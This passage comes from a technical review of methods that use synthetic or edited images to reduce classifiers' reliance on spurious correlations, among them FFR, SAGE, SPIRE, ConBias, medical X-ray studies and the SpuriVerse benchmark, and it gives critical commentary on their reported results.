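Reversing FFR's order, so that training ends on synthetic images, keeps the two sources just as separate. Worst-group accuracy was then 59.6%, practically the same as with uniform balancing, so separation alone cannot explain FFR's result. Finishing on photographs also matters, probably because it adapts the network better to the test images.

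Two further comparisons on CelebA-HQ show how much the balance of the synthetic images contributes.

| First stage | Worst-group accuracy after training on photographs |
|---|---|
| None | 58.9% |
| Synthetic images with the same correlation as the photographs | 69.6% |
| Synthetic images from prompts that do not mention gender | 77.6% |
| Synthetic images balanced by gender | 82.3% |

Nearly half of the improvement, 10.7 of 23.4 points, came without balancing, so more face images evidently helped even when they repeated the original correlation. Balancing added the rest, which is good evidence that independence in the first stage matters.

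The evidence that networks trained on both synthetic and real images use the source cue is more indirect. With additive balancing on SpuCo Animals, worst-group accuracy was 80.7% on synthetic images and 48.9% on photographs. This gap would be expected if the network classified synthetic images by the animal and photographs by the background. But FFR also did better on synthetic images (89.2% against 72.6%), so part of the gap may be because the synthetic images are easier to classify. With uniform balancing, the training set has no synthetic images for the largest groups, so a network that uses the cue should make errors on synthetic images of the usual combinations of animal and background. The worst-group score is reported without naming the group, so it can't confirm this.

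Qraitem and colleagues also plotted the networks' internal features in two dimensions. Real and synthetic images formed separate clusters after mixed training but lay closer together after FFR. The plots show that the features learned in mixed training differed between real and synthetic images, but not that this difference affected the networks' class predictions.

Another experiment pixelated, blurred and added noise to the synthetic images, making them much easier to tell from real ones. On UTK-Face, a collection of faces labelled with age and gender, worst-group accuracy fell by 7.0 points with uniform balancing, 7.3 with additive balancing and 5.6 with FFR. If the main problem were that models could tell the two kinds of image apart, accuracy should have fallen much more with mixed training than with FFR. The differences between these drops are small compared with the variation between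 runs, although the synthetic images may already have been easy to detect before they were degraded.

### Telling the network which pixels to ignore

In *Learning from Synthetic Data via Provenance-Based Input Gradient Guidance* (April 2026), Nagano, Fujii and colleagues keep mixed training but give the network more information than a class label. They use information about which parts of an image changed during editing, which they call *provenance*. If an editor repaints the background around a bird and leaves the bird alone, the unchanged pixels show where the bird is, so nobody has to outline it.

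The method works in four steps:

1. Ask an image generator to change the background of a photograph but not the object.
2. Subtract the original from the edited image, and average the absolute difference over the three colour channels at every pixel.
3. Choose a threshold automatically. Pixels that changed by more than the threshold receive a mask value M of 0, and the rest receive 1.
4. Train on the edited image with its original label, and penalise the network if the score for that label depends on the pixels marked 0.

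The penalty uses the *input gradient*, which measures how much a class score would change if each pixel changed slightly:

L = L_class + α‖(1 − M) × ∇ₓf_y(x)‖²

Here L_class is the ordinary classification loss, f_y(x) is the network's score for the correct class y, and ∇ₓ is the gradient with respect to the pixels. Multiplying by 1 − M keeps only the gradient in the repainted region. The number α sets the strength of the penalty.

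This should discourage the network from using the painted lake or forest, or any traces the generator left there. But the mask has to separate the object from everything else, whichever part is synthetic. DDB repaints the bird and keeps the background, so the penalty would have to apply to the photographed pixels.

On Waterbirds, Nagano and colleagues added 839 images edited by ALIA, an earlier method that uses an image generator. Accuracy was 62.2% with neither the edits nor the penalty, 71.4% with the edits alone, and 80.7% with both. These figures are overall accuracy, so they are not comparable with the worst-group scores of other methods, and accuracy on one group could be much lower.

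A separate experiment tested whether the location of the penalty matters. The task was to find birds in photographs, with training images made by pasting a rectangle from one picture into another. The localisation score was 62.3% without the penalty and 65.1% with the correct masks. It was 60.5% with random masks and 61.1% when the penalty applied to the whole image. Making the network less sensitive to its input therefore improved the score only when the penalty used the correct masks.

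Moderate errors in the masks reduced accuracy only slightly. When Nagano and colleagues enlarged or shrank the marked object region by up to 30%, accuracy on Waterbirds fell by at most 0.6 points. But they acknowledge that many of their automatic masks already included some background or traces of the editing.

The penalty has two limits that better masks would not remove. An input gradient describes only small changes, so a network with a gradient near zero might still change its prediction if someone replaced the whole background. The method also cannot help with spurious concepts that occupy no separate region of the image, such as a person's gender.

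### Finding rare images without group labels

Uniform balancing and FFR both require someone to name the spurious concept. SAGE, which Luo and colleagues published in September 2026, tries to find the under-represented kinds of image automatically. It has six steps:

1. Use CLIP to turn each training image into a list of numbers, and cluster the images of each class separately. The clustering method picks representative images and groups the others around them, so nobody has to set the number of clusters.
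2. Give every cluster an invented word. Fine-tune Stable Diffusion 1.5 on prompts that contain the class name and this word, so that the word comes to stand for whatever the cluster's images share.
3. Merge clusters of the same class whose invented words have ended up with similar numerical encodings.
4. Generate as many synthetic images as there are training images, with more for the small clusters.
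5. Train a classifier on the original and synthetic images together in the ordinary way.
6. Generate a small second set with equal numbers for every invented word, apart from adjustments for merged clusters, and use it to retrain the classifier's last layer.

In the fourth step, a merged cluster m with N_m training images has the probability

P(m) = (1/N_m) / Σⱼ(1/Nⱼ)

of supplying the prompt for the next image. A cluster of 25 images therefore gets ten times as many synthetic images as a cluster of 250. Without the merging step, several small clusters of nearly identical images would receive too many.

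The clusters may not correspond to the spurious concept, since a cluster may be small because of an unusual pose or lighting. Luo and colleagues checked this afterwards with the true labels. On average, 93.7% of the images in a Waterbirds cluster had that cluster's most common background, but using one cluster per class would already give 86% on the same images. The improvement over one cluster per class was larger on CelebA, where the figures were 98.2% and 58%. On MetaShift, they were 72.5% and 63%.

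The full method achieved a worst-group accuracy of 89.5% on Waterbirds, 85.7% on CelebA and 79.1% on MetaShift. Luo and colleagues also tested its two uses of synthetic images separately. The standard version of Stable Diffusion generated the untargeted images in the next table from prompts that named only the class.

| Training | Waterbirds | CelebA | MetaShift |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original images (ERM) | 73.2% | 44.6% | 64.2% |
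| With untargeted synthetic images | 70.5% | 44.1% | 65.6% |
| With targeted synthetic images | 77.5% | 49.8% | 70.3% |
| Original images, then last-layer retraining on synthetic images | 88.6% | 82.6% | 73.4% |
| Full method | 89.5% | 85.7% | 79.1% |

Untargeted images made almost no difference on CelebA and lowered worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds from 73.2% to 70.5%. This is plausible because a prompt that mentions only a waterbird usually produces water too. Targeted images helped on all three datasets, raising worst-group accuracy to 77.5% on Waterbirds and by 5.2 points on CelebA. However, this comparison used a single random seed, and the ERM score on Waterbirds varied between runs with a standard deviation of 4.2 points, so both Waterbirds changes are weak evidence on their own. The CelebA gain is more convincing because the standard deviation there was only 0.3 points.

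Last-layer retraining contributed far more than adding synthetic images to the main training set. Retraining alone gained 15.4 points on Waterbirds, compared with 16.3 for the full method, and 38.0 points on CelebA, compared with 41.1. MetaShift was the only dataset where the full method did much better than retraining alone. The retraining set consists entirely of synthetic images, so whether an image is real or synthetic cannot help predict its class at this stage.

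This order, with synthetic images last, did poorly in the FFR experiments, possibly because Qraitem and colleagues retrained the whole network, which could then adapt to the look of the synthetic images. SAGE may avoid this problem by keeping the network's features fixed and changing only how the last layer weighs them.

The score also depends on the number of images in the retraining set, and the table shows the best of three sizes for each dataset. On Waterbirds, the score was 84.1% with 312 images, 88.6% with 468 and 85.9% with 624. On MetaShift, it ranged from 62.6%, which is below ERM, to 73.4%. Without group labels, a developer would have little basis for choosing the size.

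Luo and colleagues compared the synthetic retraining sets with balanced sets of real images. The real images did slightly better on Waterbirds (89.7%) but much worse on CelebA (62.8%). The CelebA result does not show that synthetic faces are better than photographs, because the comparison left out the repeated subsampling and weight penalty of standard last-layer retraining, which does far better on CelebA with real images.

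### Comparison with methods that use no synthetic images

The next table compares SAGE with other methods. "Validation" means a method uses group labels only on held-out images, either to retrain the last layer or to choose its settings.

| Method | Generated images | Group labels | Waterbirds | CelebA | MetaShift |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ERM | No | None | 73.2% | 44.6% | 64.2% |
| MaskTune | No | None | 86.4% | 78.0% | 66.3% |
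| DISC | Yes | None | 88.7% | not reported | 73.5% |
| SAGE | Yes | None | 89.5% | 85.7% | 79.1% |
| Decompose-and-Compose | No | Validation | 92.3% | 81.9% | 78.3% |
| Last-layer retraining (DFR) | No | Validation | 92.9% | 88.3% | 72.8% |
| DDB | Yes | Validation | 93.0% | 85.8% | 81.2% |
| GroupDRO | No | Training and validation | 89.9% | 88.9% | not reported |

Luo and colleagues list DISC among the methods that don't use generated images, although its concept bank was made with Stable Diffusion. They also took most of the scores from earlier papers, so a difference of a point or two is weak evidence that one method is better than another.

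Among the methods without group labels, SAGE has the highest score on every dataset. Its largest lead is 7.7 points, over MaskTune on CelebA. Last-layer retraining on real images is simpler and beats SAGE by 3.4 points on Waterbirds and 2.6 on CelebA, but it requires labeling a few hundred validation images by group. On MetaShift, SAGE leads last-layer retraining by 6.3 points and Decompose-and-Compose by only 0.8.

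Synthetic images seem most useful when there are very few photographs of the rare groups. Averaged over the datasets and correlation levels that Qraitem and colleagues tested, adding FFR raised worst-group accuracy by 13 points for both resampling and GroupDRO, but by only four points for last-layer retraining, which already had a balanced set of photographs.

### Medical images from other hospitals

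Moving a medical classifier to another hospital often exposes it to a new combination of scanners, laboratory methods and patients. In *Generative models improve fairness of medical classifiers under distribution shifts*, Ktena, Wiles and colleagues (2024) tested whether synthetic images help classifiers handle such changes. One task was detecting cancer in Camelyon17 tissue images, which come from hospitals that use different stains.

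In one study, researchers trained a diffusion model on 302,436 labelled images and 1.8 million unlabelled ones from three hospitals. The model took the diagnosis and the hospital as inputs. They then generated the same number of images for each hospital, kept the original proportion of cancer cases, and trained a classifier on half real and half synthetic images. The test images came from a hospital whose images were not used to train either model.

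The best classifier also used random colour augmentation. Its accuracy at the new hospital was 48.5% higher, in relative terms, than that of a classifier trained on unaltered real images, but only 3.2% higher than that of one trained on real images with colour augmentation. Colour augmentation alone must therefore have improved accuracy by about 44%, and the generator added comparatively little.

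The small additional gain is also weak evidence for decorrelation. Each hospital's images were already split about evenly between cancerous and healthy tissue, so hospital and diagnosis were almost uncorrelated. The generator had also learned from 1.8 million images that the comparison classifiers never used. The experiment shows that synthetic images can help a classifier perform better on images from a new hospital, but not that they help by removing a correlation.

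Ktena and colleagues chose the proportion of synthetic images for each of three tasks based on results on validation images. The best proportion was 50% for tissue images, 75% for photographs of skin conditions and 100% for chest X-rays. Training on synthetic X-rays alone removes the source cue, because there are no real images to contrast them with.

*Improving Performance, Robustness, and Fairness of Radiographic AI Models* (Moroianu, Bluethgen and colleagues, 2025) later compared mixed training with the order used in FFR, using chest X-rays. The researchers trained a generator on X-rays and reports from one hospital in Boston. They combined the findings in each report with both sexes and four categories of race or ethnicity, which made the findings independent of these attributes in the prompts. They then used other classifiers to check whether each generated image matched the requested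 sex, race and age.

Nearly all the prompts that failed the check were for Asian patients, and about 37% of the prompts for this group failed even after repeated attempts. As a result, although the prompts were balanced, only 97,903 of the 565,154 images in the final set represented Asian patients, compared with about 156,000 for each of the other categories.

The following scores give the chance, averaged over several conditions, that a classifier ranks a random X-ray with a condition above one without it.

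| Test collection | Real only | Synthetic only | Mixed | Synthetic, then real |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MIMIC-CXR (same hospital) | 77.2% | 75.6% | 77.0% | 79.8% |
| CheXpert | 70.0% | 71.5% | 73.0% | 73.2% |
| NIH | 66.1% | 70.2% | 69.6% | 72.6% |
| PadChest | 72.1% | 75.3% | 75.3% | 78.1% |
| VinDr | 64.1% | 63.5% | 64.1% | 68.3% |

Training on synthetic images first and real ones afterwards gave the best result on all five collections, although it barely beat mixed training on CheXpert. This supports the order that Qraitem and colleagues recommend, in a different field and with far more images. Avoiding the source cue may not have caused the gain, because the two methods differed in other ways. Only about a tenth of the images in mixed training were real, whereas the two-stage classifier finished on real images alone. The mixed classifier also started from a network pretrained on ImageNet,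 and the two-stage one did not.

Moroianu and colleagues also compared how often the classifiers wrongly reported that an X-ray showed nothing abnormal. They grouped patients by sex and age, and the gap between the groups with the highest and lowest rates was smaller with the two-stage method than with real images alone. In the NIH collection, for example, it fell from 34.9 to 26.9 percentage points. The gap was smaller still for classifiers trained on the mixture, and smallest for those trained only on synthetic images. The final stage of training on real X-rays may therefore have restored some of the original bias, a risk Qraitem and colleagues warned about.

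## Transfer to photographs with many correlated concept pairs

Most of the experiments described so far targeted one or two spurious correlations that had already been identified, but ordinary photographs contain many more. For example, a tennis racket usually appears with a person, a ball, a court and a fence, and editing out the person leaves the ball, court and fence in place. Several studies have tried to weaken such correlations in everyday photographs, mostly by changing a limited number of concept pairs.

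### Separating tennis rackets from people

In *Finding and Fixing Spurious Patterns with Explanations*, Plumb, Ribeiro and Talwalkar (2021) trained a network to detect COCO's 80 kinds of object in photographs. In COCO, 99% of photographs with a tennis racket also show a person, compared with 54% of all photographs. The network detected 86.6% of tennis rackets in photographs with people, but 41.2% in photographs without them.

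Their method, SPIRE, first looks for such cases. It takes photographs that show both objects, hides one behind a grey box, and counts how often the network changes its answer about the other. Hiding the people changed the answer about the racket 63% of the time. COCO has 80 × 79 = 6,320 ordered pairs of a main object and a possibly spurious one. Plumb and colleagues tested the roughly 2,700 pairs with at least 25 training photographs of both objects. For 29 of them, the answer changed at least 40% of the time. The following table gives examples.

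| Main object | Spurious object | Share of all photographs with the spurious object | Share of photographs of the main object that also show the spurious one |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tennis racket | Person | 54% | 99% |
| Fork | Dining table | 10% | 76% |
| Frisbee | Dog | 4% | 24% |
| Tie | Cat | 4% | 1% |
| Toothbrush | Person | 54% | 54% |
| Bird | Sheep | 1% | 1% |

Ties and cats have a negative correlation, so the network treated a cat as evidence against a tie. The last two pairs have almost no correlation, yet the network relied on them. One possible reason is a dependence that involves a third concept. Another is that a grey box over a person may also hide the hand that holds the toothbrush. Conversely, when Plumb and colleagues made the correlation in 13 pairs of objects nearly complete, five of the resulting networks lost little or no accuracy on balanced photographs. A list of the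 correlations in a dataset therefore does not reliably show which ones a network uses.

SPIRE's second step adds edited photographs until the two objects are independent. The next table shows a simple case with 200 photographs. SPIRE makes four kinds of edits and adds 40 copies of each. It removes either object from photographs with both, and adds either object to photographs with neither. An earlier method, QCEC, removes one of the two objects at random.

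| Photographs with | Original | After SPIRE | After random removal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both objects | 90 | 90 | 90 |
| Main object only | 10 | 90 | 55 |
| Spurious object only | 10 | 90 | 55 |
| Neither object | 90 | 90 | 110 |
| Correlation | 0.80 | 0 | 0.29 |

Most objects in COCO are rare, so SPIRE uses a different rule there. For a positive correlation, it takes photographs with both objects and makes δ copies without the person and δ copies without the racket, where δ solves

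|both| / (|both| + |person only| + δ) = (|racket only| + δ) / (|racket only| + |neither| + δ)

The left side is the share of photographs with people that show a racket, and the right side is the same share among photographs without people. If 3% of 100,000 photographs showed rackets and everything else were as in the first table, δ would be about 2,520, and rackets would appear in 5.3% of photographs both with and without people.

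Half of the edited photographs contain a racket, which is meant to stop the grey boxes from revealing the answer, but this is about ten times the overall share. Each edited photograph also contains either a racket or a person, but never both. A network that recognised the grey boxes could therefore apply opposite rules to edited and unedited photographs, which is the dependence on source that Qraitem and colleagues proved unavoidable. Plumb and colleagues may have limited this problem by retraining only the last layer, which they did because it had worked better in their controlled tests.

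They treated all 29 pairs at once and compared SPIRE with feature splitting, which Singh and colleagues introduced in *Don't Judge an Object by Its Context* (2020). Feature splitting constrains how the network learns, without using synthetic images. The scores are average precision, which measures how well a network ranks photographs with an object above those without it.

| | Ordinary COCO | Balanced COCO | UnRel | SpatialSense |
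|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original network | 64.1% | 46.2% | 38.9% | 20.3% |
| SPIRE | 63.7% | 47.3% | 41.3% | 20.7% |
| Feature splitting | 62.5% | 44.7% | 39.6% | 18.6% |

The balanced score reweights unedited photographs so that the two objects in a pair are independent, then averages the results over the 29 pairs. SPIRE raised this score by 1.1 points and lowered the score on ordinary photographs by 0.4. UnRel and SpatialSense contain photographs of objects in unusual contexts, and the networks were not trained on either. The 2.4-point gain on UnRel is the best evidence that SPIRE's benefit transfers, since those photographs come from another source. The gain on SpatialSense was smaller than its standard deviation across runs.

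Feature splitting did worse than SPIRE on every test, although it had been the best of five earlier methods in the controlled experiments. SPIRE's own developers made the comparison, and SPIRE also needs an outline of each object.

The same approach worked far better on a single strong correlation. Plumb and colleagues trained a network to tell runways from streets, and hiding the aeroplanes changed its answer for 50.7% of runway photographs. Adding and removing aeroplanes raised balanced average precision from 48.9% to 83.2%, while ordinary average precision fell from 95.0% to 92.8%. In COCO, many other cues remain after an edit, and the average covers concept pairs whose correlations vary widely in strength.

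Weak correlations seem to matter little on their own. In the controlled experiments, no method made much difference when the correlation between two objects was 0.2 or −0.2, while SPIRE did best when it was at least 0.6 or at most −0.6.

### Removing objects for image–text retrieval

*Image–text retrieval* means finding the sentence that best fits a picture, or the picture that best fits a sentence. Kim, Koepke and colleagues (2023), in *Exposing and Mitigating Spurious Correlations for Cross-Modal Retrieval*, edited the frisbee out of a photograph of dogs and found that CLIP still retrieved sentences about a frisbee. They turned this observation into a measure called *ODmAP@k*, short for object decorrelation mean average precision:

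1. Take a photograph with at least two kinds of object, remove all objects of one kind, and fill the gap by inpainting.
2. Let the model retrieve the k sentences that fit the edited picture best.
3. Count a sentence as correct if it mentions objects that are still in the picture and none of the kind that is gone.
4. Calculate the mean average precision of these k answers. With k = 1, this is the share of pictures for which the first sentence is correct.

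The editing program also removes any other object if the first removal would cover more than 80% of it. The program skips a photograph if the edit would repaint 70% or more of it.

Kim and colleagues made training images in the same way and deleted the removed object from the caption, so that "Two dogs fighting over a frisbee" became "Two dogs fighting over". They trained CLIP on 45,467 of these edited image-caption pairs together with COCO's original photographs. They did not first select the most strongly correlated object pairs, and their program only removed objects. The edits therefore probably weakened the positive correlations without eliminating them, as random removal does in the example with 200 photographs.

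Fine-tuning CLIP with the edited images gave an ODmAP@1 of 70.1% on COCO, compared with 59.8% after fine-tuning on the original photographs alone. Ordinary retrieval hardly changed. The top-ranked sentence was correct for 65.6% of photographs instead of 65.5%, and the top-ranked photograph was correct for 48.4% of sentences instead of 48.6%. On Flickr30k, a smaller collection with only four labelled kinds of object, ODmAP@1 rose by 1.2 points and ODmAP@10 fell by 0.8 points.

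The test pictures came from the same editing process as the training pictures, which might have inflated the gain. Familiarity with inpainting explains little of it, because CLIP scored 67.9–69.1% when the training images had blurred or plain-coloured patches instead. The captions mattered more, since the score was only 61.9% when an automatic captioning model wrote the new ones. That model may have mentioned objects that were no longer there, or CLIP may have learned from the shortened captions to prefer sentences that mention fewer things. Unedited photographs with unusual combinations would have been a better test, but Kim and colleagues did not use any.

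### Filling gaps in a graph of concepts

SPIRE considers one pair of objects at a time. ConBias, a method that Chakraborty, Wang and colleagues (2024) present in *Visual Data Diagnosis and Debiasing with Concept Graphs*, also considers larger combinations:

1. Draw a graph with a node for each class and each labelled concept. Connect two nodes if they appear in the same image, and record how many images show both.
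2. Find *cliques*, meaning sets of concepts in which every two are connected. Keep the sets that occur with every class.
3. For each set, count the images in each class. The difference shows how many images the rarer class lacks.
4. Generate a background with Stable Diffusion from a prompt that names the concepts in the set, and paste a real object of the rarer class onto it.

In Waterbirds, for example, "beach" and "ocean" appear together with many more waterbirds than landbirds. ConBias therefore pastes landbirds onto generated beaches.

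Chakraborty and colleagues tested ConBias on Waterbirds, UrbanCars and COCO-GB. UrbanCars contains composite images of city and country cars with two spurious concepts, the background and an additional object. COCO-GB is a version of COCO for studying gender bias. The table gives average accuracy on a balanced test set and on one with only reversed combinations, such as landbirds on water. ALIA is the earlier generative method that Nagano and colleagues also used.

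| | Waterbirds: balanced | Reversed | UrbanCars: balanced | Reversed | COCO-GB: balanced | Reversed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ERM | 67.1% | 44.9% | 73.5% | 40.5% | 58.5% | 51.9% |
| ALIA | 69.6% | 48.2% | 74.0% | 42.5% | 58.7% | 52.4% |
| ConBias | 77.9% | 69.3% | 78.3% | 52.9% | 58.8% | 51.4% |

ConBias did well on the two datasets whose makers had built in the correlations. It made almost no difference on COCO-GB, the only one of the three with natural scenes. Chakraborty and colleagues attribute this to the small number of added images, which they limited to 260 to match ALIA. Accuracy improved when they added more, but fell after about 1,000 images.

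None of these test sets keeps the original correlation, so they do not directly measure the loss of accuracy on ordinary images. If half of the balanced Waterbirds images show reversed combinations, accuracy on images with the usual combinations must have fallen from 89.3% to 86.5%.

Searching for larger combinations helped only slightly. On UrbanCars, ConBias scored 53.2% on reversed images in a separate set of runs, compared with 51.3% when Chakraborty and colleagues balanced the background and the additional object separately. The number of cliques also grows exponentially with the size of the graph, which could make the search impractical for a collection with thousands of concepts.

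### Why fixing one correlation can expose another

*A Whac-A-Mole Dilemma* (Li et al., 2023) introduced UrbanCars and reported that methods that reduced reliance on one shortcut could increase reliance on another. UrbanCars measures reliance on shortcuts by comparing accuracy on images with the usual background and object to accuracy on images where one or both are unusual. In tests by Chakraborty and colleagues, the ERM model lost 11.2 points when only the background was unusual, 21.5 when only the object was, and 54.8 when both were. The last drop is much larger than the other two combined, which suggests that when only one shortcut was unusual, the other partly compensated for it.

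Alavi (2026), in *Peel, Don't Whack*, explains the effect with a simple model. Suppose a classifier adds up evidence from several cues that are independent of one another within each class. If a cue agrees with the class in a share p of the training images, its ideal weight is

s = ln(p / (1 − p))

Suppose the car's own appearance matches the true class in 90% of the training images, the background in 95%, and the additional object in 90%. Their weights are then 2.20, 2.94 and 2.20. The classifier adds the weight of each cue that matches the true class and subtracts the weight of each cue that doesn't, and it answers correctly if the total is positive.

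| Image | No correction | Object made independent of class | Object and background made independent of class |
|---|---|---|---|
| Usual background and object | 7.34 | 5.14 | 2.20 |
| Unusual background only | 1.45 | −0.75 | 2.20 |
| Unusual object only | 2.94 | 5.14 | 2.20 |
| Both unusual | −2.94 | −0.75 | 2.20 |

Making the object independent of the class changes the prediction in the second row from right to wrong. A city car in the countryside used to have a city object beside it, which helped to outweigh the misleading background. The classifier now ignores the object, so the background determines the prediction, even though its weight has not changed. The worst total nevertheless improves from −2.94 to −0.75. In this model, making another concept independent of the class can never lower worst-group accuracy, even when it harms particular groups.

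Alavi found the same pattern in a version of Waterbirds with two spurious concepts, the background and a watermark. All scores in the table are accuracies on groups of test images.

| Concepts made independent of class | Only the background unusual | Only the watermark unusual | Worst group |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 91.9% | 97.3% | 66.5% |
| Background | not reported | 93.5% | 93.4% |
| Watermark | 86.2% | not reported | 85.8% |
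| Both | not reported | not reported | 98.2% |

The effect does not always occur. When Chakraborty and colleagues added images that balanced only the backgrounds in UrbanCars, the loss from an unusual object fell slightly, from 21.5 to 19.4 points. Balancing the background and the object separately increased it to 23.2 points. Additional images usually weaken a correlation without removing it. The exact rule in Alavi's model applies only if every training image has randomised values for the corrected concepts.

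Under the same model, a designer need not correct every correlation. All groups are classified correctly once the weight of the class's own evidence exceeds the combined weight of the remaining spurious concepts, so it is best to correct the strongest correlations first. But many weak correlations can add up. A concept that agrees with the class in 60% of images has a weight of only 0.41, yet eight of them have a combined weight of 3.24, enough to outweigh a core cue that is right 95% of the time (2.94). If the eight concepts varied independently within each class, all of them would disagree with the class in only about 0.07% of images, so this failure would hardly affect average accuracy.

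Correcting only some of the correlations also makes labelling mistakes more harmful. Alavi pasted a bird of the other class into 5% of the training images without changing their labels. When only the background had been made independent of the class, this lowered worst-group accuracy from 93.4% to 63.4%. The watermark still matched the label in most images, while the bird had become a less reliable guide to it. Training tolerated more mistakes when both the background and the watermark were independent of the class. An editing program that occasionally changes the class by accident may therefore harm training most when the photographs contain many concepts that are still correlated with the class.

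### Correlations that nobody has labelled

Balancing the labelled concepts does not generally balance the unlabelled ones. For example, COCO has no label for tennis courts. Suppose a court appears in 95% of photographs with rackets and 1% of photographs without them. In the earlier example with 100,000 photographs, a photograph with a court would have a 75% chance of containing a racket. After SPIRE's edits, rackets and people would be independent, but a photograph with a court would still have a 61% chance of containing a racket, compared with 0.3% for a photograph without a court.

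The edited copies without rackets show empty-handed players on courts, and alone they would lower the 75% to 46%. The copies without people add more rackets on courts, which raises the figure to 61%.

Alavi tested whether correcting some concepts helps with others. A network had to tell cats from dogs in small photographs with eight artificial marks that each tended to agree with the class. Making four of the marks independent of the class lowered accuracy by an average of 42.4 percentage points on images where only some of the other four were misleading. Accuracy fell significantly in 11 of the 15 such groups and rose in none, so the network had not learned to ignore marks in general. The marks were deliberately strong, so the loss would probably be smaller in ordinary photographs.

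A network's reliance on a concept can also be harder to detect when it uses many concepts at once. With all eight marks present, changing one rarely changed the answer, because the other seven still supported it. A test that counted changed answers found no shortcut in three of five runs, but measuring how far the network's score moved revealed all eight. SPIRE counts changed answers, so it may miss a network's reliance on individual objects in crowded scenes such as kitchens, where the network could recognise a fork by the table, plates and cups together.

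Using a network's mistakes to find spurious concepts avoids the need for a complete list of them. Alavi did this with a language model that compared descriptions of difficult and easy images and suggested edits. The suggestions were mostly right, but Stable Diffusion often failed to carry them out. Depending on the dataset, only 14–43% of the accepted edits changed the true background category. Worst-group accuracy on UrbanCars was 72.0% with generated edits and 94.1% with exact ones. On the many-to-many version of Spawrious, generated edits raised worst-group accuracy from 34.1% to only 46.5%.

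A network can score well on known groups and still rely on other concepts. The survey *Navigating Shortcuts, Spurious Correlations, and Confounders* (2024) makes this point and warns that removing known shortcuts can lead a network to use unknown ones. Photographs from a different source, such as UnRel, provide a broader check because nobody chose them to match the corrected pairs.

### Co-occurrence in CLIP's training data

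Models such as CLIP learn from hundreds of millions of captioned images, which might seem to include enough unusual combinations. Qu and Xie (2025), in *Impact of Pretraining Word Co-occurrence on Compositional Generalization in Multimodal Models*, tested this with versions of CLIP trained on LAION-400M, a public collection of 400 million images from the web. They counted words in the captions and calculated the *pointwise mutual information* (PMI) of each pair:

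PMI(a, b) = log[P(a, b) / (P(a) × P(b))]

PMI is zero if two words appear together as often as independence would predict, positive if more often, and negative if less often. It therefore distinguishes unusual combinations of words from pairs whose words are rare individually. The 21,718 words in the analysis form about 236 million pairs, compared with 3,160 in COCO.

Qu and Xie used FLUX.1 to generate images of 200,000 pairs, each made up of an ImageNet class and another concept. They then measured how accurately CLIP identified the class. Its accuracy was 14 percentage points lower for the 5% of pairs with the lowest PMI than for the 5% with the highest. The gap was only slightly smaller for the largest of four CLIP versions (13.4 points) than for the smallest (14.8 points).

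FLUX.1 may have rendered unusual pairs less well, which would exaggerate this gap. Qu and Xie therefore also pasted small pictures of other objects onto real ImageNet photographs. The gap was still 10 points. Since only the pasted object changed, this is better evidence that an unusual second object can itself cause errors.

They then fine-tuned CLIP on photographs with pasted objects. The gap fell to 1 point on new photographs edited in the same way. But on the fully generated pictures, fine-tuning on the edited photographs had almost the same effect as fine-tuning on unedited ones. CLIP may have learned to ignore small pasted pictures without becoming better at recognising objects in unusual scenes.

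A model can sometimes recognize objects in a combination it never saw during training. *Pretraining Frequency Predicts Compositional Generalization of CLIP on Real-World Tasks* (2025) tests CLIP on photographs whose objects all occur in its training data, but never together. How often each object occurs in that data predicts how well CLIP handles the new combination. More varied pictures of each object may therefore help even if they do not cover every pair.

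Errors in CLIP can also affect models that use it to process images. Qu and Xie tested LLaVA, a model that answers questions about pictures, on open-ended questions from a standard benchmark. Its accuracy was 15 points higher for questions and answers whose words had the highest average PMI than for those with the lowest. The questions also differed in other ways, so this is weaker evidence than the results with pasted objects.

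### Testing and training vision-language models

*SpuriVerse* is a collection of 124 cases in which vision-language models appear to rely on misleading cues. For example, a model may say that it is raining because someone has an umbrella, although the sun is shining. Yang, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Escaping the SpuriVerse*, collected the cases in five steps:

1. Run GPT-4o on 55,911 multiple-choice questions about pictures and keep the 11,225 it answered wrongly.
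2. Ask GPT-4o which errors a spurious correlation might explain. It selected 1,717, and human reviewers accepted 194 of these.
3. Write two descriptions of a scene with the same correct answer, one with the misleading feature and one without it.
4. Generate ten pictures from each description with Stable Diffusion, and have people check them.
5. Test GPT-4o, Gemini 2.0 Flash and Qwen-VL-Max on both sets. Keep the case if at least one model does 30 or more percentage points worse with the feature.

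The last step provides some evidence that the feature caused the error, but ten pictures is a small sample. A model that was right 70% of the time on both sets would still show a difference this large by chance in about 11% of cases. With three models, up to 30% of such cases could pass.

The collection also includes cases that are not spurious correlations in the sense used here. About a third involve objects that often occur together, but in slightly more, the most prominent thing in the picture distracted the model. Other cases include mistaking a mannequin for a person. Yang and colleagues did not check whether the features were correlated in the models' training data, which is mostly unavailable.

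The evaluation covered 15 models released between 2023 and 2025. On the original 124 pictures, no model scored above 37.9%, which is below the 40.7% expected from random guessing. On ordinary questions from the same sources, the models scored between 64.0% and 85.5%. The low scores are partly due to how the questions were selected, since every question came from an error by GPT-4o. On the new generated pictures with the misleading features, scores ranged from 23.4% to 51.5%. These results may not apply to newer models.

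Yang and colleagues also tested whether training on some cases helps with others. They fine-tuned two models on 70% of the cases, used 10% for validation, and tested on the remaining 20% (about 25 cases). The table gives accuracy on the unseen cases' original pictures and on ordinary questions.

| Fine-tuning data | Llama 3.2 11B: unseen cases | Ordinary questions | Qwen2.5-VL 7B: unseen cases | Ordinary questions |
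|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 41.6% | 73.4% | 35.2% | 81.2% |
| Ordinary questions | 48.8% | 71.2% | 34.4% | 79.8% |
| Original misleading pictures | 59.2% | 66.5% | 45.6% | 81.4% |
| Generated misleading pictures | 80.0% | 56.8% | 78.4% | 67.2% |
| Generated misleading pictures and ordinary questions | 71.2% | 64.7% | 64.8% | 74.5% |

Fine-tuning on generated pictures more than doubled Qwen's accuracy on unseen cases but lowered its accuracy on ordinary questions by 14 points. Yang and colleagues conclude that the models learned to attend more to the whole scene. The models may instead have learned to avoid obvious answers, since the most obvious answer was probably wrong in every generated training picture. That would also explain why accuracy rose on new misleading pictures and fell on ordinary ones. Training equally on pictures with and without the misleading feature would help to separate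 the two explanations. Yang and colleagues generated both kinds but fine-tuned only on the misleading ones.

A prompt that told the models to look for misleading features lowered their scores on ordinary questions much less. GPT-4o's score on those questions fell by only 1.9 points, while its score on the 124 original pictures rose from 16.1% to 41.9%.

### Selected pairs and full independence

None of these studies made all the labelled objects in everyday photographs independent of one another. The table shows how far each method went.

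| Method | What it changed | What stayed correlated |
|---|---|---|
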